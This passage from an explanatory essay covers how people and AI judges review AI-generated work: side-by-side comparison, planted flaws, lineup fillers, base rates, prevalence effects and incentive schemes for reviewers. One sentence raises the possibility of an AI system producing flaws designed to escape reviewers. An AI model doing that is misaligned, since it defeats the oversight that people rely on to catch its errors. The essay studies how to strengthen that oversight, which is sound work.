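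GPT-5 chose better when it saw two answers together. On 7,000 pairs, it captured 61% of the gain, up from 21% when it chose by separate scores. Where its separate scores had tied but the ratings favoured one answer, it picked the better one about three-quarters of the time. Landesberg cautions that 500 of the 7,000 pairs were very easy, which raised both totals. In another test, the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing every possible pair within a fixed budget, and it did worse than with separate scores.

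A judge that captured all of the gain could still choose a bad answer, because the formula measures only how the choice compares with the alternatives. A team can learn how often the best available answer is unacceptable only if it lets reviewers say so.

### When users reject both answers

Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, has shown outputs side by side since 2023. A user types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The user can also vote that both are bad, much as a witness can reject a lineup.

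In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Arena's Peter Gostev reported how often users reject both answers when both models are among the top 25. They did so in roughly 17% to 20% of votes before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period shown. On software questions that call for expertise, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

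If Arena had offered only "A" and "B", each of those rejections would have become a vote for an answer the user considered bad. The 9% also leaves out users who thought both answers were bad but voted for the less bad one. But some users will have rejected good answers, and nobody checked which rejections were right. The trend is uncertain too, because people now ask harder questions and expect more. Gostev thinks this may explain why the rate has occasionally risen in some fields.

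If there is a 9% chance that both answers are bad, the share of all answers that are bad depends on how often models fail on the same requests. It would be 30% if bad answers occurred independently, and 9% if every model failed on the same requests. The true figure probably lies between these, because hard requests are hard for most models. For the same reason, a team cannot assume that asking for more versions will eventually produce a good one.

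### An absolute verdict first, then a comparison

These results suggest reviewing outputs one at a time to decide whether each is acceptable, and comparing them side by side to look for anything the reviewer missed. A reviewer with several versions of the same work could proceed as follows.

1. Look at each version alone, in random order, and check it against the written standard. Record a verdict, the reviewer's confidence and any flaw found before opening the next version.
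2. Put the versions side by side and go through the differences. For each difference, decide what the standard requires, allowing for the possibility that every version gets it wrong.
3. Add any flaws that the comparison has revealed. Withdraw an earlier flag only for a reason that would hold if the other versions did not exist.
4. Choose among the versions that still pass, or answer "none is acceptable".

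Suppose the programmer at the online shop passes all four fixes for the double charges, then notices side by side that only version C spares customers who are not logged in from losing genuine orders. The second step requires the programmer to ask which customers should lose a genuine order, and the answer is none, so the comparison has led the programmer to a flaw in all four versions. If all four had treated customers the same way, the comparison would not have pointed to the flaw.

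The main drawback of using both methods is the added time. At the speeds Zouhar and colleagues recorded, checking three translations one at a time takes 233 seconds per segment, and checking them side by side takes 161. Doing both in full would take 394 seconds, about 70% longer than single review alone. The second pass should be quicker when the reviewer already knows the text, and a team can skip it when every version has failed. The team may also need to limit how many versions a reviewer compares at once. The six translators who answered a question about this limit put their own maximum at between two and four.

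The extra review costs little with AI judges. At the prices Popov and colleagues give, reviewing 10,000 translated segments once individually and once in pairs would cost about $160 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about $13,400 with the untrained human reviewers. In the first step, the team should send each output to the AI judge in a separate request so that the judge can't compare them. In the second step, the team should repeat the comparison with the versions in a different order and treat the verdict as doubtful if it changes.

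Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and some parts have more support than others. The evidence for comparing outputs to find errors is direct but limited to translation, where Popov and colleagues found that comparison helped people and Zouhar and colleagues found fewer marks. The evidence for recording the single verdict first is indirect. Translators gave higher scores when they saw several versions together, and style swayed AI judges more when they judged outputs in pairs, so a verdict recorded beforehand should be less exposed to both effects. However, reviewers might defend that verdict and search less carefully afterwards. The rule about withdrawing flags is also untested, and it probably makes reviewers flag more, which would add false alarms as well as hits.

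Letting reviewers answer "none is acceptable" has the strongest logical case, because without that option a reviewer who sees only flawed versions has to accept one. Arena's users choose the equivalent often enough to show that people will use it. Whether they use it at the right times is unknown, and a reviewer under pressure to deliver something might rarely choose it.

A team could test the procedure on outputs whose flaws it knows, randomly assigning reviewers to single review, side-by-side review, or one followed by the other. Some sets should contain only sound versions and others only flawed ones, because a reviewer who only compares versions with each other must make errors on those sets. The team should calculate d′ and c from the verdicts on individual versions, and separately count how often reviewers chose a flawed version to install.

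## Mixing in known-good work and planted flaws

A test like this needs outputs whose quality the team already knows, some sound and some with planted flaws. Eyewitness researchers have studied how closely fillers should resemble the suspect, and many airports test their staff with planted threats.

### Choosing fillers and checking that a lineup is fair

Fillers can draw guesses away from an innocent suspect and expose unreliable witnesses, but only if the suspect does not stand out. To check this, researchers ask mock witnesses to pick the suspect from the lineup. These people did not see the crime and know only the culprit's description or, in some versions, only that one face may stand out. In a fair lineup of six, they should choose each face about a sixth of the time.

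Suppose half of the mock witnesses pick the suspect and a tenth pick each filler. A common measure, Tredoux's E, turns these shares into an effective number of faces:

E = 1 / (sum of the squared shares) = 1 / (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 3.3

A perfectly even lineup of six would score 6. E does not show which face stands out, so researchers also report the suspect's share of the choices, which here is three times what it should be.

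Mock witnesses can also find a problem that would not affect real ones. Menne and colleagues tested lineups in which software had altered the fillers' photographs, as German law requires to protect the fillers' identities. Only the suspect's photograph was unaltered, and the alterations can leave blurred or doubled edges. In the mock-witness test, these lineups were less fair than lineups with unaltered photographs. Eyewitnesses showed the same bias when the researchers discouraged them from rejecting the lineup and warned them that one photograph might stand out. With ordinary instructions, the bias disappeared, perhaps because people looking for a face they remember ignore odd edges.

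Fillers can also resemble the suspect too closely. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* distinguishes fairness from similarity. A lineup is fair if the suspect doesn't stand out to someone who has never seen any of the people in it. A lineup of six near-identical men would meet that standard, but even a good witness would fail at it. In *Lineup fairness*, discriminability fell when the fillers were very similar to the suspect, which fits the feature-detection theory.

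The usual advice is therefore to match fillers to the witness's description and let other features vary. But *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* found no benefit from less similar fillers, although its researchers had predicted they would work best. With the least similar fillers, witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often than chance. The researchers had matched fillers on general demographic characteristics, not on a description, so those lineups may have been unfair.

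### Fillers for fingerprint examiners

A fingerprint examiner usually compares a print from the crime scene with one print from the suspect, which is much like a showup. In 2013 Wells, Miko Wilford and Laura Smalarz proposed an "evidence lineup" that mixes the suspect's print with filler prints from other people. An examiner who doesn't know which print is the suspect's can't be swayed by hearing that the suspect has confessed. Matches to fillers would also reveal errors that normally go unnoticed, and examiners might learn from this feedback not to be overconfident.

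Rath, Rocha and colleagues, including Smalarz, tested this last claim in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025). They showed a short training video to 347 undergraduates and, in a second experiment, 105 forensic science students. Each participant then judged eight sets of prints, half of which contained a match. Some saw only the suspect's print, while others saw it among three fillers that closely resembled the crime-scene print. The researchers immediately corrected anyone who matched a filler.

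| Judgment | Undergraduates, no fillers | Undergraduates, with fillers | Forensic students, no fillers | Forensic students, with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect matched | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Innocent suspect matched | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| "No match", suspect guilty | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| "No match", suspect innocent | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

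Fillers prevented about two-thirds of the matches to innocent suspects, but also many correct matches. The undergraduates' d′ works out to about 0.8 with or without fillers, so fillers did not make them better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. If half the suspects are guilty, fillers raise the share of suspect matches that are correct from 65% to 74%. They also lower the share of "no match" verdicts that are correct from 67% to 56%, which makes it harder for an innocent suspect to clear his name.

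The feedback did not eliminate overconfidence. With fillers, participants' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. Without fillers, the undergraduates' confidence almost equaled their accuracy, and the forensic students were slightly underconfident. The fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. However, these comparisons count matches to fillers as errors, and the police would discard those matches. When undergraduates were at least 91% confident that a suspect's print matched, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. Practising examiners, who have far more training, might respond differently to the fillers and the feedback.

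The loss of correct matches need not carry over to AI review. In an evidence lineup, the examiner can choose only one print, so an examiner who picks a filler misses the guilty suspect's print. A reviewer who gives a separate verdict on each output can flag a planted flaw and also flag the next output.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners already work this way. They inspect X-ray images of bags one after another, and a system called threat image projection adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to some of them. Screeners get feedback, and European rules require those at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they catch too few planted threats.

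The images are not always convincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, and sometimes it was where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. Images of bags looked more realistic when they had more clutter and overlapping objects.

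Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still find the rates useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test. A bigger danger is that screeners will learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

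Planting flaws can also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong things. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or O. Each student did the task once with only these screens and once with extra screens mixed in. The extra screens always contained a target and were followed by feedback. When every extra target was a T, students found more of the Ts on the original screens but no more of the Os. In a later eye-tracking experiment, the researchers planted one letter more often than the other, and students looked first at shapes resembling that letter. If a team plants only calculation errors, its reviewers might therefore get better at finding those but no better at finding other kinds of error.

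### Planted errors in papers and medical notes

Most tests of this kind in AI review have used AI systems as the reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. In one case, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

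The best of the 11 systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had disclosed all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the possibility that they had left something out. The systems ran between March and June 2026, and companies have since released stronger models.

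Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the ones unrelated to the planted errors were right. Some may have been, because the papers had problems of their own before Litvak changed them. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more planted errors, so some of the difference between them may come from how readily they comment.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers. They had AI systems review both the altered papers and copies without the planted errors. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and a different one caught 81% in machine-learning papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on the unaltered copies were clearly false.

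That figure is the share of comments that were wrong, not the share of sound work that the systems flagged, so it can't be used to calculate d′. Unaltered papers also aren't necessarily sound. The researchers' own system made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly false. The others either identified real problems or were debatable.

AI judges have particular trouble with omissions in medicine too. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations, each with a checked note and a copy containing one error. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and assessed each note. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to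 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The AI judges detected omissions better when they had something specific to look for. The version that had done best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes (d′ of about 0.1). An AI judge told to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes (d′ of about 1.2), but it still missed most of the omissions.

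Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and found omissions about as often as factual mistakes, so their approval was a poor safeguard against either. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show that people are better than AI judges at noticing omissions.

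### Accepted work as a baseline

A team that wants to measure false alarms needs sound work, most obviously work that somebody has already accepted. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each change.

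The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Without this baseline, METR would have blamed the AI agents for every rejection. It therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that an AI model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed automated tests.

The reviewers rejected the other 32% of the human-written changes without being able to run the usual automated checks, and some may have noticed real problems that earlier reviewers had missed. But they considered about 85% of the human-written changes at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details on which programmers disagree. The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about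 54% to 80%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its error margins. The AI model in the example could therefore score anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Accepted work can be much worse than it looks. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers commonly use as model answers. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, and the two collections they came from averaged 7 and 11 differences per note. A team that treated those notes as sound would count reviewers' correct flags as false alarms. Teams should recheck their "known-good" items, preferably with several people working separately, and drop any on which they disagree.

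### How many known items to include

Suppose the online shop plants 20 flaws and a reviewer catches 14 of them, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result:

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of flaws, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Planted flaws | Caught | 95% interval |
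|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

With 20 planted flaws, the shop can't tell whether the reviewer misses half of all flaws or one in seven. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 might have a true catch rate of only 84%. A pass mark would be unfair with so few flaws. If the shop required 12 catches out of 20, a reviewer who catches 70% of flaws in the long run would fail one test in nine, and one who catches only half would pass one test in four.

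The shop can collect results over several months before it judges anyone, or pool its reviewers' results to judge a procedure instead of a person. Planting flaws more often would be quicker, but a higher share of flawed work can shift a reviewer's criterion. The shop should also spread the flaws across documents, because the formula is valid only if catches are independent, and ten errors in one document usually provide less information than one error in each of ten. The shop also needs enough sound items, because the same formula applies to the false-alarm rate.

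### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to planted flaws is that reviewers may catch them at a different rate from natural ones. Litvak points out that this can happen because the individual planted flaws are unlike real ones or because the mix of kinds of flaw is different.

A team can correct for the mix of flaws in its test if it knows how common each kind is in real work. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong facts and 30% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. But in three audits of medical notes written by AI systems, which Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If omissions make up 80% and wrong facts the rest, the reviewer's catch rate in real work is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. The team therefore has to report results for each kind separately, and it needs a thorough check of a random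 sample of real outputs to learn the mix. That check will still undercount any kind of flaw the checkers tend to miss.

The shop could make the individual flaws realistic by reusing old changes that later caused complaints, such as the one that discarded genuine orders, and giving them to reviewers who have not seen them. Somebody eventually noticed all of these mistakes, so the shop should also add subtler flaws and omissions of its own. Somebody must then check that each planted flaw really is a flaw. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

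The shop could also adapt the mock-witness test by showing people several changes, without telling them what the code is supposed to do, and asking which one contains a planted flaw. If they pick the right one more often than chance, something other than the flaw, perhaps a different style of comment, may be revealing which one it is. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI outputs, and the experiments with altered photographs suggest that it would sometimes cause needless concern.

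Reviewers should probably know that the queue contains planted flaws, but not where they are. Keeping the flaws secret would be hard, because someone has to remove each one before customers receive the change, and a reviewer who reports one should learn that it was planted before trying to fix it. But reviewers who expect a test may check more carefully than usual. If so, their catch rate would overstate how well they review work without planted flaws.

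With these precautions, planted flaws are more reliable for comparing reviewers or procedures than for estimating how many natural flaws reviewers miss. Even a comparison can mislead if one reviewer has learned to recognise the planted items, or if an AI system produces flaws designed to escape notice, which ordinary planted mistakes would not represent.

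## Setting the threshold when flaws are rare

A team can plant flaws to measure what share of them reviewers catch, but it also needs to know how often a flag is right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, and reviewers flag 80% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones. They catch 80 flawed outputs and miss 20. They also flag 495 sound outputs, so only 80 of their 575 flags, or about 14%, are right.

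### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds that a flagged output is flawed = odds before the check × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

Before the check, the odds that an output is flawed are 1 to 99. The hit rate is 16 times the false-alarm rate, so the odds after a flag are 16 to 99, or a 14% chance. For half of the flags to be right, the hit rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate, so reviewers who catch 80% of the flaws could flag only about 0.8% of the sound work.

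Few reviewers are that good, and it may be easier to screen the outputs first so that a larger share of those they review are flawed. Suppose an automatic screen flags 400 of the 10,000 outputs, and 80 of the 400 are flawed.

| | Reviewers check everything | Reviewers check what the screen picks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 10,000 | 400 |
| Flawed outputs among them | 100 (1%) | 80 (20%) |
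| Flaws caught | 80 | 64 |
| False alarms | 495 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 80% |
| Flaws missed in total | 20 | 36 |

The reviewers now have far less to read, and most of their flags are right. But 20 flawed outputs never reach them, and they miss 16 of the 80 that do. The table assumes that they do as well on the outputs the screen flags as on the rest. They may do worse, because sound work that the screen flagged by mistake may look wrong to a person too.

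### How many suspects are guilty

The police have the same problem with lineups, except that they don't know the base rate of guilty suspects. It probably varies considerably from place to place, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*. The only numerical estimate for real lineups comes from the Houston trial, where Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* that 35% of the suspects were guilty.

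They obtained the figure from the same model that gave the d′ values for Houston. Witnesses identified the suspect in 36% of the simultaneous lineups. According to the model, they identified about 91% of guilty suspects and 8% of innocent ones, so

36% = share guilty × 91% + share innocent × 8%.

This gives a guilty share of about 34%. However, the total would also be 36% if half of the suspects were guilty and witnesses identified only about 65% of them. The model uses the witnesses' confidence to distinguish these possibilities. If witnesses remembered so poorly that they missed a third of the culprits, many of their correct identifications should have been hesitant. But they were highly confident in 49 of the 68 identifications, which fits a smaller number of culprits whom they remembered well. When the researchers set the guilty share to 50%, the model fitted the data significantly worse.

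When Wixted and Mickes tried the method on Ayala's experiment, it estimated that 45% of suspects in simultaneous lineups and 60% in sequential ones were guilty. The true shares were 50% and 61%. When they created a mixture in which 35% of the suspects were guilty, the estimates were 32% and 37%.

If the Houston lineups were unfair, as critics suspect, the true share was probably lower than 35%. The estimate also assumes that guilty and innocent faces vary equally in how familiar they look. Wixted and colleagues made this assumption because it had worked for an experiment with 908 people, but Rotello and Chen argue that the two variances usually differ in recognition memory. Even if the estimate is right, it describes only one robbery division in 2013.

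The base rate can affect the reliability of an identification more than the choice of lineup does. If 35% of the suspects placed in lineups are guilty, the Houston hit and false-alarm rates imply that 82% of the suspects identified from sequential lineups are guilty, compared with 86% from simultaneous ones. Police using sequential lineups could also reach 86% by raising the share of guilty suspects in their lineups from 35% to about 41%. If they put people in simultaneous lineups on hunches and only 10% were guilty, 56% of the identified suspects would be guilty.

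Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, made such comparisons across many published experiments. They found that even modest changes in the base rate can matter more than the lineup features researchers usually study. They therefore argue that the justice system should treat the base rate as something it controls, and they ask whether police should need reasonable suspicion before putting anyone in a lineup. Such a rule would work like the automatic screen. It would keep innocent people whom police suspect on a hunch out of lineups, but it would also keep out some culprits.

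### The threshold that costs least

The low share of correct flags in the first example may suggest that the reviewers flag too much. Whether they do depends on the costs of the two errors. A reviewer should flag an output if

chance that it is flawed × cost of a miss > chance that it is sound × cost of a false alarm.

Let p be the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often flawed outputs look like this one than sound outputs do. Bayes' rule then turns the condition into a threshold:

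flag when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If 1% of outputs are flawed and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/50, or about 2. The reviewer should flag any output that looks at least twice as typical of flawed work as of sound work. An output right at that threshold has only about a 2% chance of being flawed.

The following table shows what this rule implies for Ana, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, if she checks 10,000 outputs of which 1% are flawed.

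| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Flaws caught | Sound work flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.01% | 60% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22% | 1.1% | 16% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 97% | 63% | 1.5% |

In the first row, Ana should pass almost everything, so the team could save her time by skipping the review. In the third row, she is doing what the team needs even though 95% of her flags are wrong. The reviewers in the first example, whose flags were right 14% of the time, have the best threshold for their skill if a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm.

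### Why people miss rare targets

Under the formula, reviewers should demand more evidence as flaws become rarer, and people do so even when they shouldn't. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Later experiments found this prevalence effect in airport screeners and radiologists too. Targets are normally rare in such jobs. For example, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

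Some of this caution is reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging an item should be 99 times higher when 1% of items are flawed than when 50% are, so a participant who only wants to maximize accuracy should pass most doubtful cases. The danger is that people are just as reluctant to flag a flaw when missing it could kill someone.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people third-of-a-second clips from dashboard cameras and asked whether they contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when 50% did, because participants used a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard when hazards were rare. Letting participants correct mistaken key presses did not eliminate the effect, and neither did warning them about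 it.

The effect in that experiment depended on telling participants after each clip whether they were right. People without such feedback can shift in the opposite direction. In a 2018 experiment by David Levari and colleagues, people sorted patches of colour into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, they began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. Reviewers of AI work often learn of their mistakes late or never, so it's hard to predict which way a low base rate will shift their criterion.

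Simple remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. People found more rare targets only when the researchers interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants got feedback. This also produced more false alarms.

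A majority vote among several reviewers can miss more flaws than the average reviewer does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous "blast" cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed slightly more.

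If seven reviewers err independently and each catches 40% of the flaws, a majority vote catches only 29%, because at least four have to notice the same flaw. If the team instead acts whenever at least two reviewers flag an output, it catches 84%. When each reviewer also flags 5% of the sound work, the two-vote rule flags 4.4% of it. Real reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller, but the team can set the number of votes required without changing anyone's behaviour.

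### Balanced feedback and recalibrated ratings

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a website where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants sorted blood cells into blasts and others. A third of the images were feedback items, and the website showed the right answer after each one and based prizes on these items alone. The other two-thirds were the real work, and 20% of them showed blasts. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback items at 20% for some participants and 50% for others. They also had some participants answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

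When blasts made up 20% of the feedback items, individual participants missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, participants missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the real work had not changed. A team can therefore shift its reviewers' threshold for flagging a flaw by changing the share of flawed items in the feedback.

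Balanced feedback can also shift the criterion too far. By the formula, people who want to be right about as many feedback items as possible should use a threshold of 1 when half of the items are blasts, and 4 when a fifth are. A threshold of 1 is best for real work with 20% blasts if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but for real work with 1% flaws, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad. A team that considers a miss 50 times as bad could correct for this by scoring a false alarm on the balanced items as twice as bad as a miss, which would raise the threshold to 2.

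Asking for probabilities lets the team set the threshold itself. It can collect the ratings and flag everything above 2%, or whatever chance of a flaw the costs justify. But the ratings have to be accurate, and in this experiment they were too low. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula that they fitted to the feedback items:

ln[new / (1 − new)] = α × ln[old / (1 − old)] + β

A positive β raises every rating. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for example, a rating of 36% becomes 75%.

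Correcting each participant's ratings separately backfired when 20% of the feedback items were blasts. Individual participants missed almost 60% of blasts, perhaps because each had judged too few feedback items for a reliable correction. When the researchers averaged nine people's corrected ratings and counted anything above 50% as a blast, the group still missed about 55%. A second correction, fitted to the group averages, reduced the miss rate to 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

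This is the most promising result for any of the remedies, because the group missed far fewer blasts with only a small increase in false alarms. But it comes from only one task, and 20% is not very rare. At a base rate of 1%, a team might need thousands of ordinary outputs to collect enough known flaws for the correction. It could instead use a feedback set in which half the items are flawed, but the corrected ratings would then be far too high for real work. To adjust them by Bayes' rule, the team would have to divide the odds implied by each rating by 99.

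Developers often use human reviewers' labels to train AI systems, which can learn the same reluctance. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the yes-or-no labels, and the classifiers missed 24% of the blasts in new pictures.

### Deciding whether to look

Reviewers of AI work can save effort by checking less, which participants who see a clip for a third of a second can't do. A belief that flaws are rare may therefore affect how much reviewers check as well as how they judge what they find. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model reviewed AI-written briefs that each gave nine figures from three companies' financial reports, and it could look up the source of any figure. Lijo told it that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an error reaching the client would lose 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore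 took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At a 2% error rate, it checked none of the figures in about three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked all of them in 54% of the briefs, and at 10% and above it always did so. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

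Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs contained errors, when 30% did. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, none of them did. The false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it described the claim as unverified and then checked nothing.

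The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it. The loss came entirely from not looking up those figures, so balanced feedback on borderline cases would not have fixed it. Lijo tested only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and points out that the experiment provides no evidence about the prevalence effect in people.

Lijo also works out how long a person should check if the chance of finding a flaw is the same in every minute. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find a flaw that is there, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it escapes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

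chance that an unfound flaw remains × 1/5 × (600 − 10) > 1,

so the reviewer should stop when that chance falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. This stopping point doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. If its error rate falls from 30% to 3%, the reviewer can stop about 11.5 minutes sooner, but 0.85% of the finished work will still be flawed. Better AI makes the work faster and no more reliable, until the error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile.

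In this model, trusting the AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per output once escaped flaws are counted, while one who believes it is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that whether a better AI improves the joint result depends on how workers misjudge its ability and adjust their effort.

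### Paying for vigilance

Even reviewers who know the true error rate may check too little if someone else suffers the consequences of the errors they miss. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this problem grows as AI improves. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a company may rationally delay a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or give up human review and accept occasional failures.

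Suppose the online shop can't observe how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. A careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $2 and corrects 80% of the AI's mistakes. The check makes a difference only when the AI has made a mistake, so the bonus has to be at least $2 / (0.8 × the AI's error rate) to make a careful check worthwhile.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
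|---|---|
| 10% | $25 |
| 1% | $250 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 |

The shop would also have to pay this bonus for nearly every output, since nearly all are correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. More complicated rules may only slow the increase. Ordinary spot checks don't help either, because the AI is usually right on the outputs the shop checks.

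Their solution is to pay for planted errors. Suppose the shop plants a flaw in 5% of outputs and pays the reviewer $50 for each one corrected. If a careful check corrects 80% of planted flaws, it earns 0.05 × 0.8 × $50, or $2, on average. This covers the effort of checking, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the planted flaws without checking, and must supply the right answer to earn the bonus. If flagging alone earned the bonus, reviewers would earn the most by flagging everything, so the shop would also have to charge for false alarms.

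Yin and colleagues proved their results for workers who respond only to money and effort, and tested the method in simulations. Experiments with people suggest that pay helps but may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two favoured different targets. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, caring about the task for its own sake reduced the effect, as did misleading feedback.

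### Matching the remedy to the cause

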